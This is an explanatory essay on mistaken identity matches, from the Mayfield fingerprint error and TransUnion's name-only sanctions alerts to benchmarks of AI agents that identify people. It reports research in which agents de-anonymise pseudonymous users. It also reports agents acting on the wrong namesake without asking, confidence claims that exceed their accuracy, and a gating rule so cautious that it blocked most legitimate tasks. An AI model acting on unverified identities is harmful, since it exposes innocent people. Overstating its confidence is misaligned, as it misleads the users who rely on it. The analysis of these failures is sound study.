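On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked other countries for help. The FBI searched databases holding the prints of more than 47 million people, and an examiner concluded that the print came from Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon. A second examiner and a unit chief agreed.

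The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May and held him for two weeks. A court-appointed expert also attributed the print to him. Spanish police then matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and the FBI withdrew its identification and apologised. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General investigated the error and published its report in 2006.

Its *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case* describes how the search worked. The software returned up to 20 of the most similar prints from each database, and it ranked Mayfield's fourth. His print was in the criminal file because police had arrested him as a teenager, on a charge that was later dismissed. The list showed no names, so the examiner did not know who Mayfield was or that he was a Muslim. After deciding that the fourth print matched, he stopped comparing the others on that list, which was normal practice.

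Daoud's prints were not in the databases, so every candidate was the wrong person. Ten features of the print on the bag were consistent with both men's fingers. The FBI's standard for an identification was 100 percent certainty, but the Inspector General found no systematic study of how often two people's prints are this similar. The court-appointed expert later said he had never seen or read of prints from different people that shared even eight such features.

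That experience was a poor guide to what a search of 47 million people would turn up. Suppose that one person in 100 million has a print this similar to the one on the bag. An examiner who compared prints from 10,000 suspects a year for 35 years would have less than a 1 percent chance of seeing such a lookalike, but the FBI's search would produce 0.47 of them on average. If there was a 5 percent chance that the bomber's own prints were on file, a match this close would be right only about 10 percent of the time (0.05/(0.05 + 0.47)). The 1 in 100 million and 5 percent figures are invented, but they show how a lookalike can be the most likely explanation for a close match in a very large search, even if an expert has never seen one in a whole career.

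The Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes* reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. The FBI's software was designed to find the most similar prints, so it also found those most likely to confuse an examiner. A suspect whom detectives have found in some other way is much less likely to have a misleadingly similar print. One expert, who had spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints of mistaken identifications, recalled 25 to 30 such errors. All but one involved candidates from computer searches. His figures fit the explanation, but they do not give an error rate because he did not say what share of all comparisons began with such a search.

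The examiners also made the fit look better than it was. Of the 15 features that the first examiner charted, five matched nothing on Daoud's finger. The Inspector General concluded that examiners had read those five into blurred parts of the print after seeing Mayfield's fingerprint. The whole upper left of the print looked different from Mayfield's finger, and the examiners explained this as a second touch, perhaps by someone else. Spanish police had told the FBI in April that their own comparison was negative.

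The FBI then learned facts about Mayfield that seemed to support the match. He had married an Egyptian immigrant and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. But nothing linked him to the Madrid bombings, and the FBI had no evidence that he had recently travelled abroad.

### Finding the detail that separates them

Before an agent acts on a good fit, it should estimate how many other people would fit equally well, then look for a detail on which those people would differ. It can make the estimate by multiplying the size of the pool by the share of people who have each detail, adjusting for details that go together, such as a name and an age. For the candidate at 38 percent, that gives 1.5 other people, and asking for the town would rule out nearly all of them.

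Among the Crosscheck pairs where both registrations had been used to vote, the last four Social Security digits distinguished lookalikes very well. Chance would produce only about 0.15 matches among the 1,476 pairs of different people, so nearly all of the seven matching pairs must have been one person registered twice.

The agent should also look for other people who fit. If it stops at the first good match, as the FBI examiner did, it cannot know whether someone else fits just as well. Finding no one else is reassuring only if the search would have found any other match that existed. A complete staff list can show that a firm has only one Daniel, but a web search that returns one Daniel may have missed others who have no web page, including the right one.

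## Watchlist matches and the people wrongly flagged

Sometimes a record already contains the detail that distinguishes two people, but nobody uses it. In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez and his wife went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, to buy a car. After they agreed on a price, the dealership ran a credit check. The report on Ramirez came from TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit-reporting companies, and carried the alert "INPUT NAME MATCHES NAME ON THE OFAC DATABASE". The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) lists terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans generally may not do business. The salesman told Ramirez that he was on a "terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car.

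According to the appeals court opinion in *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (Murguia, 2020), the report also gave the birth dates of the two listed men whose names had supposedly matched Ramirez's. One was born in 1951 and the other in the 1960s, while the report gave Ramirez's birth year as 1976. His middle initial matched neither man's. The salesman refused to check further, though he eventually sold the car to Ramirez's wife. Ramirez was worried enough to cancel a family holiday abroad.

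### Matching on a first and last name

TransUnion had sold these alerts since 2002 as an addition to its credit reports. It sent the customer's name to a software company, Accuity, which compared it with the names on the OFAC list. Before TransUnion put a tax lien or a bankruptcy on someone's report, it matched at least one more identifier, such as an address or birth date. It made an exception for the sanctions list because some entries contained no birth date or address. Those gaps justified not requiring a matching birth date, but TransUnion should still have checked for a conflicting one when the list included it.

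TransUnion had already lost a lawsuit over a false watchlist match. *Cortez v. Trans Union, LLC* (McKee, 2010) describes how Sandra Cortez tried to buy a car in Colorado in 2005. Cortez was born in Chicago in 1944, but TransUnion's report linked her to a woman on the watchlist who had a similar name and was born in 1971. Cortez waited for hours while staff talked of calling the FBI. That evening the dealership decided that she was "probably" not the listed woman and let her have the car.

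Cortez complained to TransUnion four times. The company told her that her report contained no such alerts, but only the copies it sent to consumers left them out. The copies it sold to businesses still included them, and more than a year later a landlord received one of those copies. TransUnion's policy was never to reinvestigate disputes about the alerts. A jury awarded Cortez $50,000 in compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000, and the appeals court upheld the reduced award in August 2010.

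TransUnion then began to require an exact match on first and last name instead of accepting similar names. Murguia reports that this cut the false-positive rate from about 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. If those are shares of all the people checked, a million credit checks would still produce 5,000 false alerts. Very few people on the list apply for American car loans, so nearly every alert would be wrong. TransUnion presented no data showing that any of its matches had been correct.

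### The duty of "maximum possible accuracy"

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires credit-reporting companies to "follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" in their reports. A company is not liable for every error. The court in Cortez's case explained that judging whether a procedure is reasonable means weighing the harm an inaccuracy could do against the burden of preventing it. For Cortez, the harm was being mistaken for a terrorist or drug trafficker, and the burden was comparing two birth dates. The cost rule for deciding when to check makes the same comparison with numbers.

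TransUnion argued that its report was accurate because "match" meant "possible match". McKee rejected this because the alert did not describe the names as similar or the match as possible, and the dealership, having asked about one particular customer, would naturally take the answer to be about her. He wrote that the standard "requires more than merely allowing for the possibility of accuracy". He compared the alert to a report in an earlier case that said someone was "involved" in a credit card scam, which was true but would mislead almost anyone who read it, because she had been one of the scam's victims.

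In 2022, the same appeals court returned to the reader's point of view, requiring judges in its circuit to ask how a reasonable reader would understand a credit report when they decide whether it is inaccurate or misleading (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Third Circuit Uses Reasonable Reader Standard*, 2022).

In November 2010, TransUnion changed the wording of its alerts to "potential match", but the report Nissan received three months later still had the old wording. The change was probably not enough, because any two people who share a name are a potential match, so the phrase gives a lender almost no basis for a decision. The complaint in a later lawsuit, *Al Shaikli v. Trans Union LLC*, cites a 2017 ruling in Ramirez's case for the view that calling people "possible" matches falls short of the standard.

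In November 2021, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued an advisory opinion that matching records by name alone is not a reasonable procedure under the Act. The bureau withdrew it in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. The withdrawal did not change the Act or overturn the Cortez decision, so a company that matches on names alone can still lose in court. But Cortez binds federal courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, whereas the advisory opinion had applied the same reading of the Act nationwide.

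### What the Supreme Court counted as harm

Ramirez sued on behalf of himself and 8,184 other people who had asked for their credit reports between January and July 2011 and received similar letters about the list. Both sides agreed that TransUnion had sent potential creditors reports on 1,853 of the 8,185 in those seven months. The alerts on the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's files during that time.

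| Stage | People entitled to damages | Award per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury | 8,185 | $984.22 statutory and $6,353.08 punitive | About $60 million |
| Appeals court, 2020 | 8,185 | $984.22 statutory and $3,936.88 punitive | About $40 million |
| Supreme Court, 2021 | 1,853 on the accuracy claim | Sent back to the lower courts | About $9 million at the 2020 rate |

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that people can claim damages in federal court only if they have suffered a concrete harm. It found that the 1,853 people TransUnion had flagged to businesses met this test, because telling a business that a customer may be a terrorist closely resembles defamation. TransUnion objected that "potential match" was not literally false. The majority answered that being labelled a "potential terrorist" does much the same kind of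 harm as being labelled a terrorist.

The majority compared the other 6,332 alerts to an insulting letter left in a desk drawer. The risk that TransUnion might have sent them out later was not enough to sue over, just as a woman who gets home safely ahead of a reckless driver cannot sue him for a crash that never happened. According to the CFPB's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, the US government had taken the other side, arguing in its brief that everyone in the group had faced a material risk of harm.

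The 6,332 people also argued that many of their reports had probably gone to creditors at other times, since people rarely request their own credit report unless they are planning to borrow. The agreed figures covered only seven of the 46 months for which they claimed damages. The majority called this "a serious argument" but held that they should have proved it at trial.

The Court assumed that TransUnion had broken the law and decided only who could claim damages, so it did not rule on whether matching on names alone was reasonable. Its decision gives great legal weight to the moment when a company passes on a false match. The desk-drawer comparison fits an AI agent with a stored profile less well, because the agent may use a false match in later tasks without anyone deciding to send it. The person would have little chance of finding out beforehand.

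### How a possible match becomes a fact

Everyone between the sanctions list and Ramirez could leave it to somebody else to check whether he was the person listed. Accuity compared the names. TransUnion passed on the result under a contract that made its customers solely responsible for acting on a match and forbade them to refuse anyone "based solely" on the alert. The salesman treated the alert as if the check had already been done. Ramirez heard that he was on a terrorist list, when the original finding was only that two people had the same name.

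The Treasury had tried to prevent this. McKee quotes its guidelines, which advised credit bureaus to say only that a person's information was similar to a listed person's unless they had verified the match. In October 2010, Treasury officials also warned TransUnion that a product without "rudimentary checks" could harm innocent consumers.

The penalties encourage businesses to refuse customers who might be listed. Dealing with a listed person can bring fines of up to $10 million and, in serious cases, decades in prison. Turning away an innocent customer usually costs the business one sale. Suppose selling to a listed person would cost a dealer $1 million and losing a sale would cost $2,000. If the dealer cannot check whether the match is correct, refusing has the lower expected cost whenever the match probability is above 2,000/1,002,000, or 0.2 percent. Adding $10,000 for the harm to the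 customer raises this threshold to only 1.2 percent.

Under these low thresholds, weak evidence justifies interrupting a sale, but not refusing the customer when a check is available. Comparing the birth dates on Ramirez's report would have taken less than a minute. The finance manager who dealt with Cortez did look up the OFAC list and planned to compare birth dates if he found a matching name. Cortez still spent an afternoon under suspicion, but she was able to buy the car.

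TransUnion also had little reason to reduce false alerts before the lawsuits. Businesses bought the product to avoid dealing with listed people, so they would have minded missing a listed person far more than getting a false alert. The people harmed by false alerts weren't paying for the product, and many couldn't object because their own copies of the report left the alerts out.

An agent that passes a match to a person or another agent can likewise fail to convey how uncertain the match is. "Same first and last name; birth dates 25 years apart; nothing else checked" is a more useful message than "Potential match." But the recipient still has to conclude that the records belong to different people, and the Nissan salesman did not conclude this from the dates on his report. The agent that compares the records should therefore rule out such a match itself instead of passing it on with a warning.

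### Whose names collide most often

A rule that matches only names will misidentify people more often in groups where many share the same few surnames. A brief that the UC Berkeley Center for Consumer Law and Economic Justice (2021) filed with two other organisations in support of Ramirez cites the 2010 US census, in which 26 surnames covered a quarter of the Hispanic population and 16.3 percent of Hispanic people had one of the ten most common. The brief reports that surnames are also more concentrated among Asian and Black Americans than among non-Hispanic White Americans.

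On average, each of those ten surnames belonged to about 1.6 percent of the Hispanic population, or more than 800,000 people, so a listed person with one of them has a great many possible namesakes. Hispanic surnames are also very common on the sanctions list, which makes the problem worse. According to the brief, nearly a quarter of the people on the list came from Mexico, Venezuela or Colombia.

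This is good evidence that the risk is unequal, but it doesn't show how unequal, because the brief does not compare false alert rates between ethnic groups. Advocates also wrote the brief. First names matter too, since TransUnion's later rule required both first and last names to match. A company could measure the inequality by counting its false alerts per 1,000 customers in each ethnic group.

The brief argues that a false alert linking someone to terrorism or drug trafficking is especially harmful to people who already face that stereotype, and to non-citizens applying for permanent residence. An organisation that bases the confidence it requires on the harm to an average customer would underestimate the harm to these groups.

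### The Treasury's steps for checking a hit

OFAC rewrote its advice on checking a possible match in September 2026. It now recommends six steps:

1. Find out which list produced the hit, because screening software often searches lists that OFAC does not maintain.
2. Establish whether the hit concerns a listed name or something else, such as a country under sanctions.
3. Compare all the details in the list entry with what is known about the customer, and ask for documents if necessary.
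4. If several details agree and nothing disqualifies the match, decide whether it is valid. If it is, check whether an exemption or licence allows the transaction.
5. If nothing allows it, freeze the property or reject the transaction, as the rules require.
6. Report the action to OFAC within 10 business days, and keep a record of how the organisation reached its decision.

In the third step, the organisation mainly looks for differences between the customer and the listed person. It checks whether only the first or last name matches, and whether the customer has a different birth date, identification number or nationality. If the listed person is well known, it can also compare published photographs with the customer's passport. If the organisation can reasonably conclude that the match is not valid, it may go ahead with the transaction.

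Looking for details that conflict with the watchlist entry works well because a namesake will always match on name and may also match on country and language. A conflict on a reliable identifier, such as a birth date from an official register, can be enough to rule out a match.

A different city should count for much less. OFAC's example of a close match has the same full name, birth date and country but a different city. The guidance leaves the organisation to judge how much each difference matters.

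The procedure is weakest when the list entry contains few details, because staff cannot use a name alone to rule out anyone who shares it. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative* reports that in 2026 the department removed 84 people and organisations from the list, some of which had too little information for effective screening. It also improved the identifying information in 22 other entries. Missing details about the customer are easier to fix, and the older version of OFAC's advice told staff who lacked much of this information to go back and get more.

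The Treasury's public search tool shows why comparing names is not enough. According to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, its score measures how similar two names are, and 100 means an exact match. An innocent person with the same name as a listed terrorist would therefore score 100. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* lets users set the lowest score they want to see, but raising it will never remove an exact namesake and may remove a listed person whose name someone has spelled differently.

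The older advice was to telephone OFAC after finding a number of similarities. The new version states that OFAC does not confirm matches or false positives, so organisations now have to make the final decision themselves. An agent could do most of the comparison in the third step, but it would need to record which details conflicted and which it could not compare. Otherwise, a reviewer could not tell whether the agent had found no conflict or had not checked.

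### Airline passengers and the redress number

Airlines had similar trouble with two US government lists. People on the No Fly List may not board, while people on the Selectee List may fly only after extra screening. Until 2009, airlines themselves checked passengers against both lists, often using little more than a name. Senator Edward Kennedy told a Senate hearing in 2004 that airline staff had repeatedly stopped him because of a name on a list.

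In 2006, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about half of the tens of thousands of possible matches referred to the government's Terrorist Screening Center over two years were misidentifications. The referrals came from airlines, border officers, police and others. Many more false matches were never referred to the center. In 2008, the Department of Homeland Security reported that one large airline was dealing with about 9,000 false matches a day.

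The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) finished taking over the comparison in November 2010, under a programme called Secure Flight. Airlines now send it each passenger's full name, birth date and sex before issuing a boarding pass. If birth dates were spread evenly over 55 years and had to match exactly, the date alone would reduce 9,000 false matches a day to about one every two days. The real improvement must be smaller, because some list entries have incomplete dates and a cautious system allows for errors. If the system accepted any date within a five-year range, about 800 of the 9,000 would remain.

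The TSA predicted that more than 99 percent of passengers would be able to print boarding passes at home under the new system. That figure can't be compared with the earlier ones, because it counts all passengers, most of whom had never had a problem. It also allows for many errors, since the TSA screened about 904 million passengers in 2024, and wrongly stopping one in 1,000 would affect about 900,000 journeys a year. The GAO found in 2014 that the TSA did not have adequate measures of Secure Flight's accuracy, and the agency does not appear to publish a current misidentification rate. Checking birth date and sex almost certainly prevented many false matches, but the public figures do not show how many.

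Travellers who are repeatedly stopped can apply to the Department of Homeland Security with copies of their identity documents. The department gives each applicant a redress number, an extra identifier that the traveller enters when booking a flight. If the department has established that the applicant is not the person on the list, Secure Flight can use the number to find that decision and tell the two apart, because the listed person does not have that number.

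A redress number doesn't remove anyone from a watchlist, and it can't clear a traveller who really is on the No Fly List. An innocent traveller has to notice the pattern, apply for the number and include it in every booking, although the mistake was the government's. A traveller who forgets to include it may be stopped again. The number works only for air travel, so it would not have helped Ramirez buy a car.

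## How well AI agents find the right person

Sanctions-screening software compares a customer with a fixed list of names, but an AI agent that searches the web has to find its own candidates, and the right person may not be among them. Lermen and colleagues, whose results on large candidate pools were discussed earlier, measured how well agents identify people this way. Their agents started from a description of a person and looked for the name, whereas an office agent usually has the name and needs the right record or address.

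### Testing on people who had linked their own accounts

Researchers can score such a test only if they know who everyone is, and they usually don't know who is behind a pseudonym. Lermen and colleagues therefore collected 338 Hacker News users whose public account pages linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles, personal websites and other details that would directly identify the person, but kept broader details such as institutions and interests. The agent received this summary and searched the web.

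Of the 337 people in the published counts, the agent named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for 86. It found 67 percent of the people, and 90 percent of the names it gave were right. The researchers also ran three smaller tests.

| People sought | Number | Right | Wrong | No name given | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 90% |
| Reddit users on academic forums | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 72% |
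| Reddit users discussing their careers | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 90% |
| Scientists in published interviews | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 | 82% |

The scientists had spoken to Anthropic, which published the interviews with some details removed. Nobody had a list of the scientists' names, so the researchers judged the agent's answers by hand and could not be certain which were right. The small tests are also imprecise. Nine right answers out of ten are compatible with a true precision between about 60 and 98 percent.

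Precision stayed high partly because the agent often gave no name. If it had guessed in the 86 Hacker News cases where it named no one, and been right a quarter of the time, its precision would have fallen from 90 to 73 percent.

### Recall in a pool of 89,000 accounts

The web test gave only one pair of precision and recall values, because the agent decided when to give up. To measure the trade-off between the two, the researchers used the system described earlier, which matches LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, to search for 987 people in the full pool of about 89,000 accounts. The system shortlisted accounts by text similarity, then used language models to choose a candidate, check the match and assign it a confidence level.

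| Method | Recall at 90% precision | At 98% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity only | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Language models, low reasoning effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| Language models, high reasoning effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

More reasoning made no real difference when one answer in ten could be wrong, but it helped a lot when only one in a hundred could be. It also helped in a harder test, which matched Reddit users' comments in a general film forum to their comments in specialist ones. With one answer in ten allowed to be wrong, high reasoning effort raised the share of users correctly matched from 5.2 to 8.5 percent. The amount of evidence mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The system found 3.1 percent of people who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

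The 45.1 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. It represents 445 people, so at 99 percent precision the system made only four or five mistakes. The paper's analysis of pool size gives 33.0 percent at the same precision with the full pool, and a few more mistakes among the most confident answers could explain the difference.

If recall kept falling by about nine percentage points for each tenfold increase in the pool, it would be 27 percent with 100 million candidates, though nobody has tested a pool of that size. The researchers also found that recall did not fall to zero when very few of the people sought were in the pool, but that test was too small to establish the precision.

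### Why real cases may be harder

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that even the edited profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. People who link a pseudonymous account to their real name have little reason to hide where they work or live. Everyone in the Hacker News test also had a LinkedIn profile, which many people don't.

The researchers expect recall to be lower in real cases but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay the same, because a well-calibrated system would abstain when it had little evidence. Even if that is right, precision would fall. If the agent made the same 25 mistakes but found only 20 percent of the 338 people, it would give 68 right names and 25 wrong ones, a precision of 73 percent. The rate of wrong guesses could also rise, because a vague description fits more people and so produces more plausible wrong matches.

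Some everyday tasks are easier than this test because the user knows the person and can answer questions. But those tasks usually start from a name, which other people may share. The researchers removed the names, so their results provide little evidence about how often agents confuse people with the same name.

### What makes a confidence score usable

If right matches usually score higher than wrong ones, a developer can choose a cut-off and discard the matches that score below it. If an agent compares its score directly with the required confidence, its scores must also be calibrated, so that about 95 percent of the matches it scores at 95 percent are right. Scores can rank matches well without being calibrated. For example, if an agent scored every right match at 99 percent and every wrong one at 98 percent, a cut-off of 98.5 percent would separate them perfectly, but every match scored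 at 98 percent would be wrong.

Lermen and colleagues measured how well three kinds of score rank matches. At high precision, text similarity found 4.4 percent of people, while the system with language models found 45.1 percent, partly because the models also chose better candidates. In the film test, the model's stated confidence also worked much better than a score based on the difference in similarity between the top two candidates.

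In the third method, pairwise comparison, a model looks at two proposed matches, each for a different person, and picks the more plausible one. Many such comparisons are used to rank all the matches. In the film test, this method did worse than stated confidence. Its recall was 3.6 percent against 8.7 percent at 90 percent precision, and 0.7 percent against 3.1 percent at 99 percent precision. However, a smaller model made the comparisons, so we can't tell from this test which method is better. In another test, on Reddit comments from different years, pairwise comparison clearly beat text similarity, and the system found about a third of people at 99 percent precision.

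An agent looking for one person can't use pairwise comparison, because the method needs a large batch of matches to compare. It also only ranks the matches, without giving the probability that each is correct. The researchers used the model's stated confidence only for ranking too. They chose each cut-off by checking which answers were right, so "90 percent precision" describes all the matches above a cut-off as a group, whatever confidence the model had stated.

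### Stated confidence after a long search

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. *LoHoSearch* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out long searches, sorts answers into five bands by stated confidence and computes

error = Σ (nᵢ/N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

where nᵢ is the number of answers in band i, N is the total, and the other terms are the share of answers that were right and the average stated confidence in that band. A perfectly calibrated agent scores zero.

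Agents working on long tasks score far worse than that. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents stated an average confidence of 77 percent halfway through their tasks but succeeded in only 31 percent of them, and the calibration error was 46 percentage points. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65 percent and the error to 34 points. Both errors almost exactly equal the difference between average confidence and the success rate. That happens only if confidence is too high in practically every band, so the lower confidence scores were unreliable too.

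Confidence scores can still be useful for ranking. *BrowseConf* (2025) found that on hard web searches, agents were right much more often when they stated high confidence than low confidence.

Agents are especially overconfident when several candidates fit. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 210 questions, each describing an obscure target using only details it shares with a better-known alternative. The agent could search the web or ask yes-or-no questions of a simulated user who knew the distinguishing details. For comparison, the researchers also gave models those details at the start.

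| Model | Right when it had to ask | Calibration error | Right with all the details | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.7% | 69 | 67.9% | 21 |
| OpenAI o3 | 10.0% | 42 | 71.5% | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 87 | 70.0% | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.7% | 75 | 65.3% | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5% | 80 | 59.1% | 26 |

The same models were much better calibrated when the description fitted only one answer. This suggests that their stated confidence mostly reflected how well a candidate fitted the description, and depended little on how many others would fit equally well.

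These errors are larger than an average user would see, because the researchers rewrote any question that at least two of three test models could answer without asking. The questions were not limited to people, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. *DualStake* (2026) notes that the calibration of research agents has received relatively little attention. Nobody appears to have published a calibration error for agents' judgments about who a person is.

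### Tests with people who share a name

Few tests make an agent choose between people with the same name before it acts. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) tested five models on 60 office tasks they built, such as emailing "Alex" when several people have that name. The models always picked the right tool, but with four ordinary agent setups they used it on the wrong person, document or event in 24 to 26 percent of runs. In tasks with colliding names, the rate was 20 percent. When the request did not contain enough information to identify the target, the models still acted in 92 to 100 percent of runs.

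The researchers then added a rule that the agent could act only if its best candidate was well supported and clearly ahead of the next one. Otherwise it had to ask or hold off. The rule eliminated wrong targets but cut the share of tasks completed from 74 to 32 percent. Per 100 tasks, the agent avoided 26 wrong actions and gave up about 42 right ones. If nobody answered its questions, the rule would be worthwhile only when a wrong action does more than 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good (42/26). Answers from the user would recover many of the lost tasks.

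The rule was also more cautious than the ambiguity required. The agent held off in 68 percent of runs, although the target was impossible to work out in only about 8 percent. The researchers report no unnecessary questions, but they counted a question as unnecessary only if the task had a single plausible target. The ordinary setups also had to act because the test did not let them ask, so 20 percent is not an estimate of how often agents confuse namesakes in real offices.

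Tests of people-search products mostly don't measure whether a product identifies the right person. *PeopleSearchBench* (2026) ran 119 searches, such as finding senior engineers at a given company, on four products. Between 8.2 and 24.6 percent of results were false positives. The benchmark scores whether a returned person meets the search criteria, not whether the product confused that person with a namesake. The software that checked the results relied on web searches, so it could have confirmed someone's job from a namesake's page. Lessie, the company whose product ranked first, helped to make the benchmark.

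*Beyond coauthorship* (2026) includes a small test of name matching alone, using academic databases. Two Claude models judged whether each of 372 pairs of similar author names belonged to the same person, based on details such as journals, paper titles and coauthors. They agreed on only 42 percent of the pairs. For seven pairs, both models were at least 80 percent confident that the names belonged to the same person, but they were wrong about one. That pair was two researchers with different Korean given names but the same surname and many of the same coauthors.

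### Whether agents notice ambiguity and ask

More benchmarks test whether agents ask when a request is unclear, though most concern products, events or facts rather than people. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated phone with contacts, email and a calendar. One group of tasks was impossible, contradictory or ambiguous, and the agent had to ask the user about the problem. GPT-5 passed 51.9 percent of these tasks at high reasoning effort and 20.6 percent at minimal effort. Claude 4 Sonnet passed 24.2 percent and GPT-4o 4.4 percent. Newer models have improved on many agent tests, but *OmnilingualGAIA2* (August 2026) still listed handling ambiguity among the skills on which leading agents had the most room to improve.

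Agents resolve ambiguity better by asking the user than by searching more. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on multi-step questions with ambiguous points planted along the way, most commonly a description that fitted several people or things. Agents that searched and then asked a simulated user resolved 93.4 percent of these points, compared with 56.5 percent for those that guessed early and 51.9 percent for those that searched heavily before guessing. The models chose when to ask, so some of the difference may reflect which points they found easy, but the gap appeared in every model.

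Agents noticed factual errors in a question more easily than descriptions that fitted several candidates. A factual error conflicts with what the agent finds, whereas a page about the wrong person can match everything the agent knows. Reminding agents that questions might be ambiguous helped them notice more of these problems, but raised their average share of correct final answers only from 28.6 to 33.7 percent.

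An agent that doesn't ask can still choose correctly by luck. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents had to select items on websites after seeing what a user had seen. Reviewers examined 78 runs in which the agent selected the right item. In 69 of them, at least two items were still plausible when the agent chose, and it had neither asked nor found evidence to decide between them. A success rate that includes such guesses overstates how well the agent will do when the most likely-looking candidate is wrong.

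The newest models still ask too few clarifying questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra asked one in 23.0 percent of information-seeking tasks, where users often left requirements unsaid. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8 percent, and no other model exceeded 5 percent. Across all models, 24 percent of the questions were about something the user had left out, while 53 percent were about something the user had already stated. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents, the best agent asked for 44.3 percent of the details that only the user could supply.

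### How searches go wrong

An agent may look only for evidence that a candidate matches and overlook evidence that they don't. In the interview test, the agent proposed 11 names, but Lermen and colleagues rejected two because the transcripts contradicted the scientists' academic profiles. In a study of failed searches, Deng and colleagues attributed 87.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's failures to settling on the wrong candidate despite searching and asking questions. GPT-5 failed mostly by answering after asking almost no questions, which accounted for 70.5 percent of its failures.

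The way agents search encourages this. Once an agent adds a candidate's employer to its query, nearly every result will be about that candidate, and the growing number of pages can look like confirmation that the agent has found the right person.

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) gives an example with two passages about different men named Peter Cusack. One describes a London sound artist who played in a quartet from 1978 to 1986. The other describes a rugby league player who made his first-grade debut in Sydney in 1998 and worked part-time as a plumber. The passages don't contradict each other, so a model could combine them into a coherent biography of a musician who took up rugby. The dates are the best clue that these are two people, because a man who was performing in 1978 would probably have been close to 40 at his rugby debut.

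Developers have begun to guard against confusing people who share a name. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that collects a public expert's work from the web, first checks whether the expert's name is ambiguous. If it is, the tool asks the user to choose, or stops if no user is present. *Hypothesis-Driven Deep Research with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a filter that scores how well each search result matches the subject, using shared words and similarity of meaning. Such a filter should remove a rugby player from research on a musician with the same name, but it would probably let through another musician with that name.

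A model can also mistake one person for another without searching. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) includes a question about a researcher in wireless communications, and GPT-4o-mini confidently described machine-learning work in its answer.

An agent can also count the same evidence repeatedly when people belong to the same research group, as it can with the copied pages and shared households discussed earlier. The two Korean researchers shared coauthors because they were in the same group, and people in one group also tend to share journals and topics.

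**Trusting false pages.** Match weights are based on the assumption that a detail would probably differ if the candidate were someone else. That assumption fails when an impostor who wants to receive another person's documents copies that person's job, town and photograph onto a new profile. The copied details are about as likely to match for the impostor as for the real person, so each adds about log2(1), or zero, bits of evidence. Useful evidence has to come from a source that the impostor can't edit, such as an employer's staff directory.

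Pages can mislead an agent even when nobody wrote them to deceive. News reports correcting the accusation against Ashley MacIsaac put his name next to the offences, and software that reads only fragments of those reports could repeat the mistake. The tests by Deng and colleagues and by Tao and colleagues used ordinary search results, so they do not measure how well agents resist pages written to deceive them.

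### What a stated 95 percent can support

When an agent states 95 percent confidence in one candidate and 60 percent in another, that is a reason to examine the first candidate before the second. But a stated 95 percent does not justify emailing a test result. The clinic in the earlier example needed a match probability of 95.2 percent to send one without a check, and the agents in *Last Step Matters* succeeded about half as often as their final confidence implied. An agent may also be 95 percent sure that it has completed a task without having considered whether the Daniel in the contact list was the right one, so it should state its confidence in the person's identity separately.

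The clinic can correct the stated figures by running the agent on labelled cases, meaning searches for which it already knows the right answer. If the agent states between 90 and 99 percent in 200 of these searches and is right in 140, the clinic should treat such an answer as about 70 percent likely to be right. When there are too few cases to fill each band, it can fit a curve instead:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a × ln(s/(1 − s)) + b

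Here s is the stated confidence, p is the corrected one, and software chooses a and b to fit the labelled cases. With invented values of 0.6 for a and −0.9 for b, a stated confidence of 80 percent becomes 48 percent, 95 becomes 70, and 99 becomes 86. The agent would have to state more than 99.8 percent to reach the 95.2 percent that the clinic requires. If it reports only whole percentages up to 99, it can never email a result without a check.

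Recalibration brings an agent's stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy, but it does not help the agent tell people apart. If the agent states 95 percent for every candidate, the corrected figure will also be the same for every candidate, whether or not that candidate is the right person.

The correction holds only for searches like the labelled ones. For example, half the people sought in the labelled cases might be in the pool, but only a tenth of those sought in real use. If nearly all the wrong answers come from searches for absent people, the odds that an answer is right then fall ninefold, and an answer with a corrected confidence of 70 percent has only a 21 percent chance of being right. Common names may need a separate correction, and a new version of the model needs a new one.

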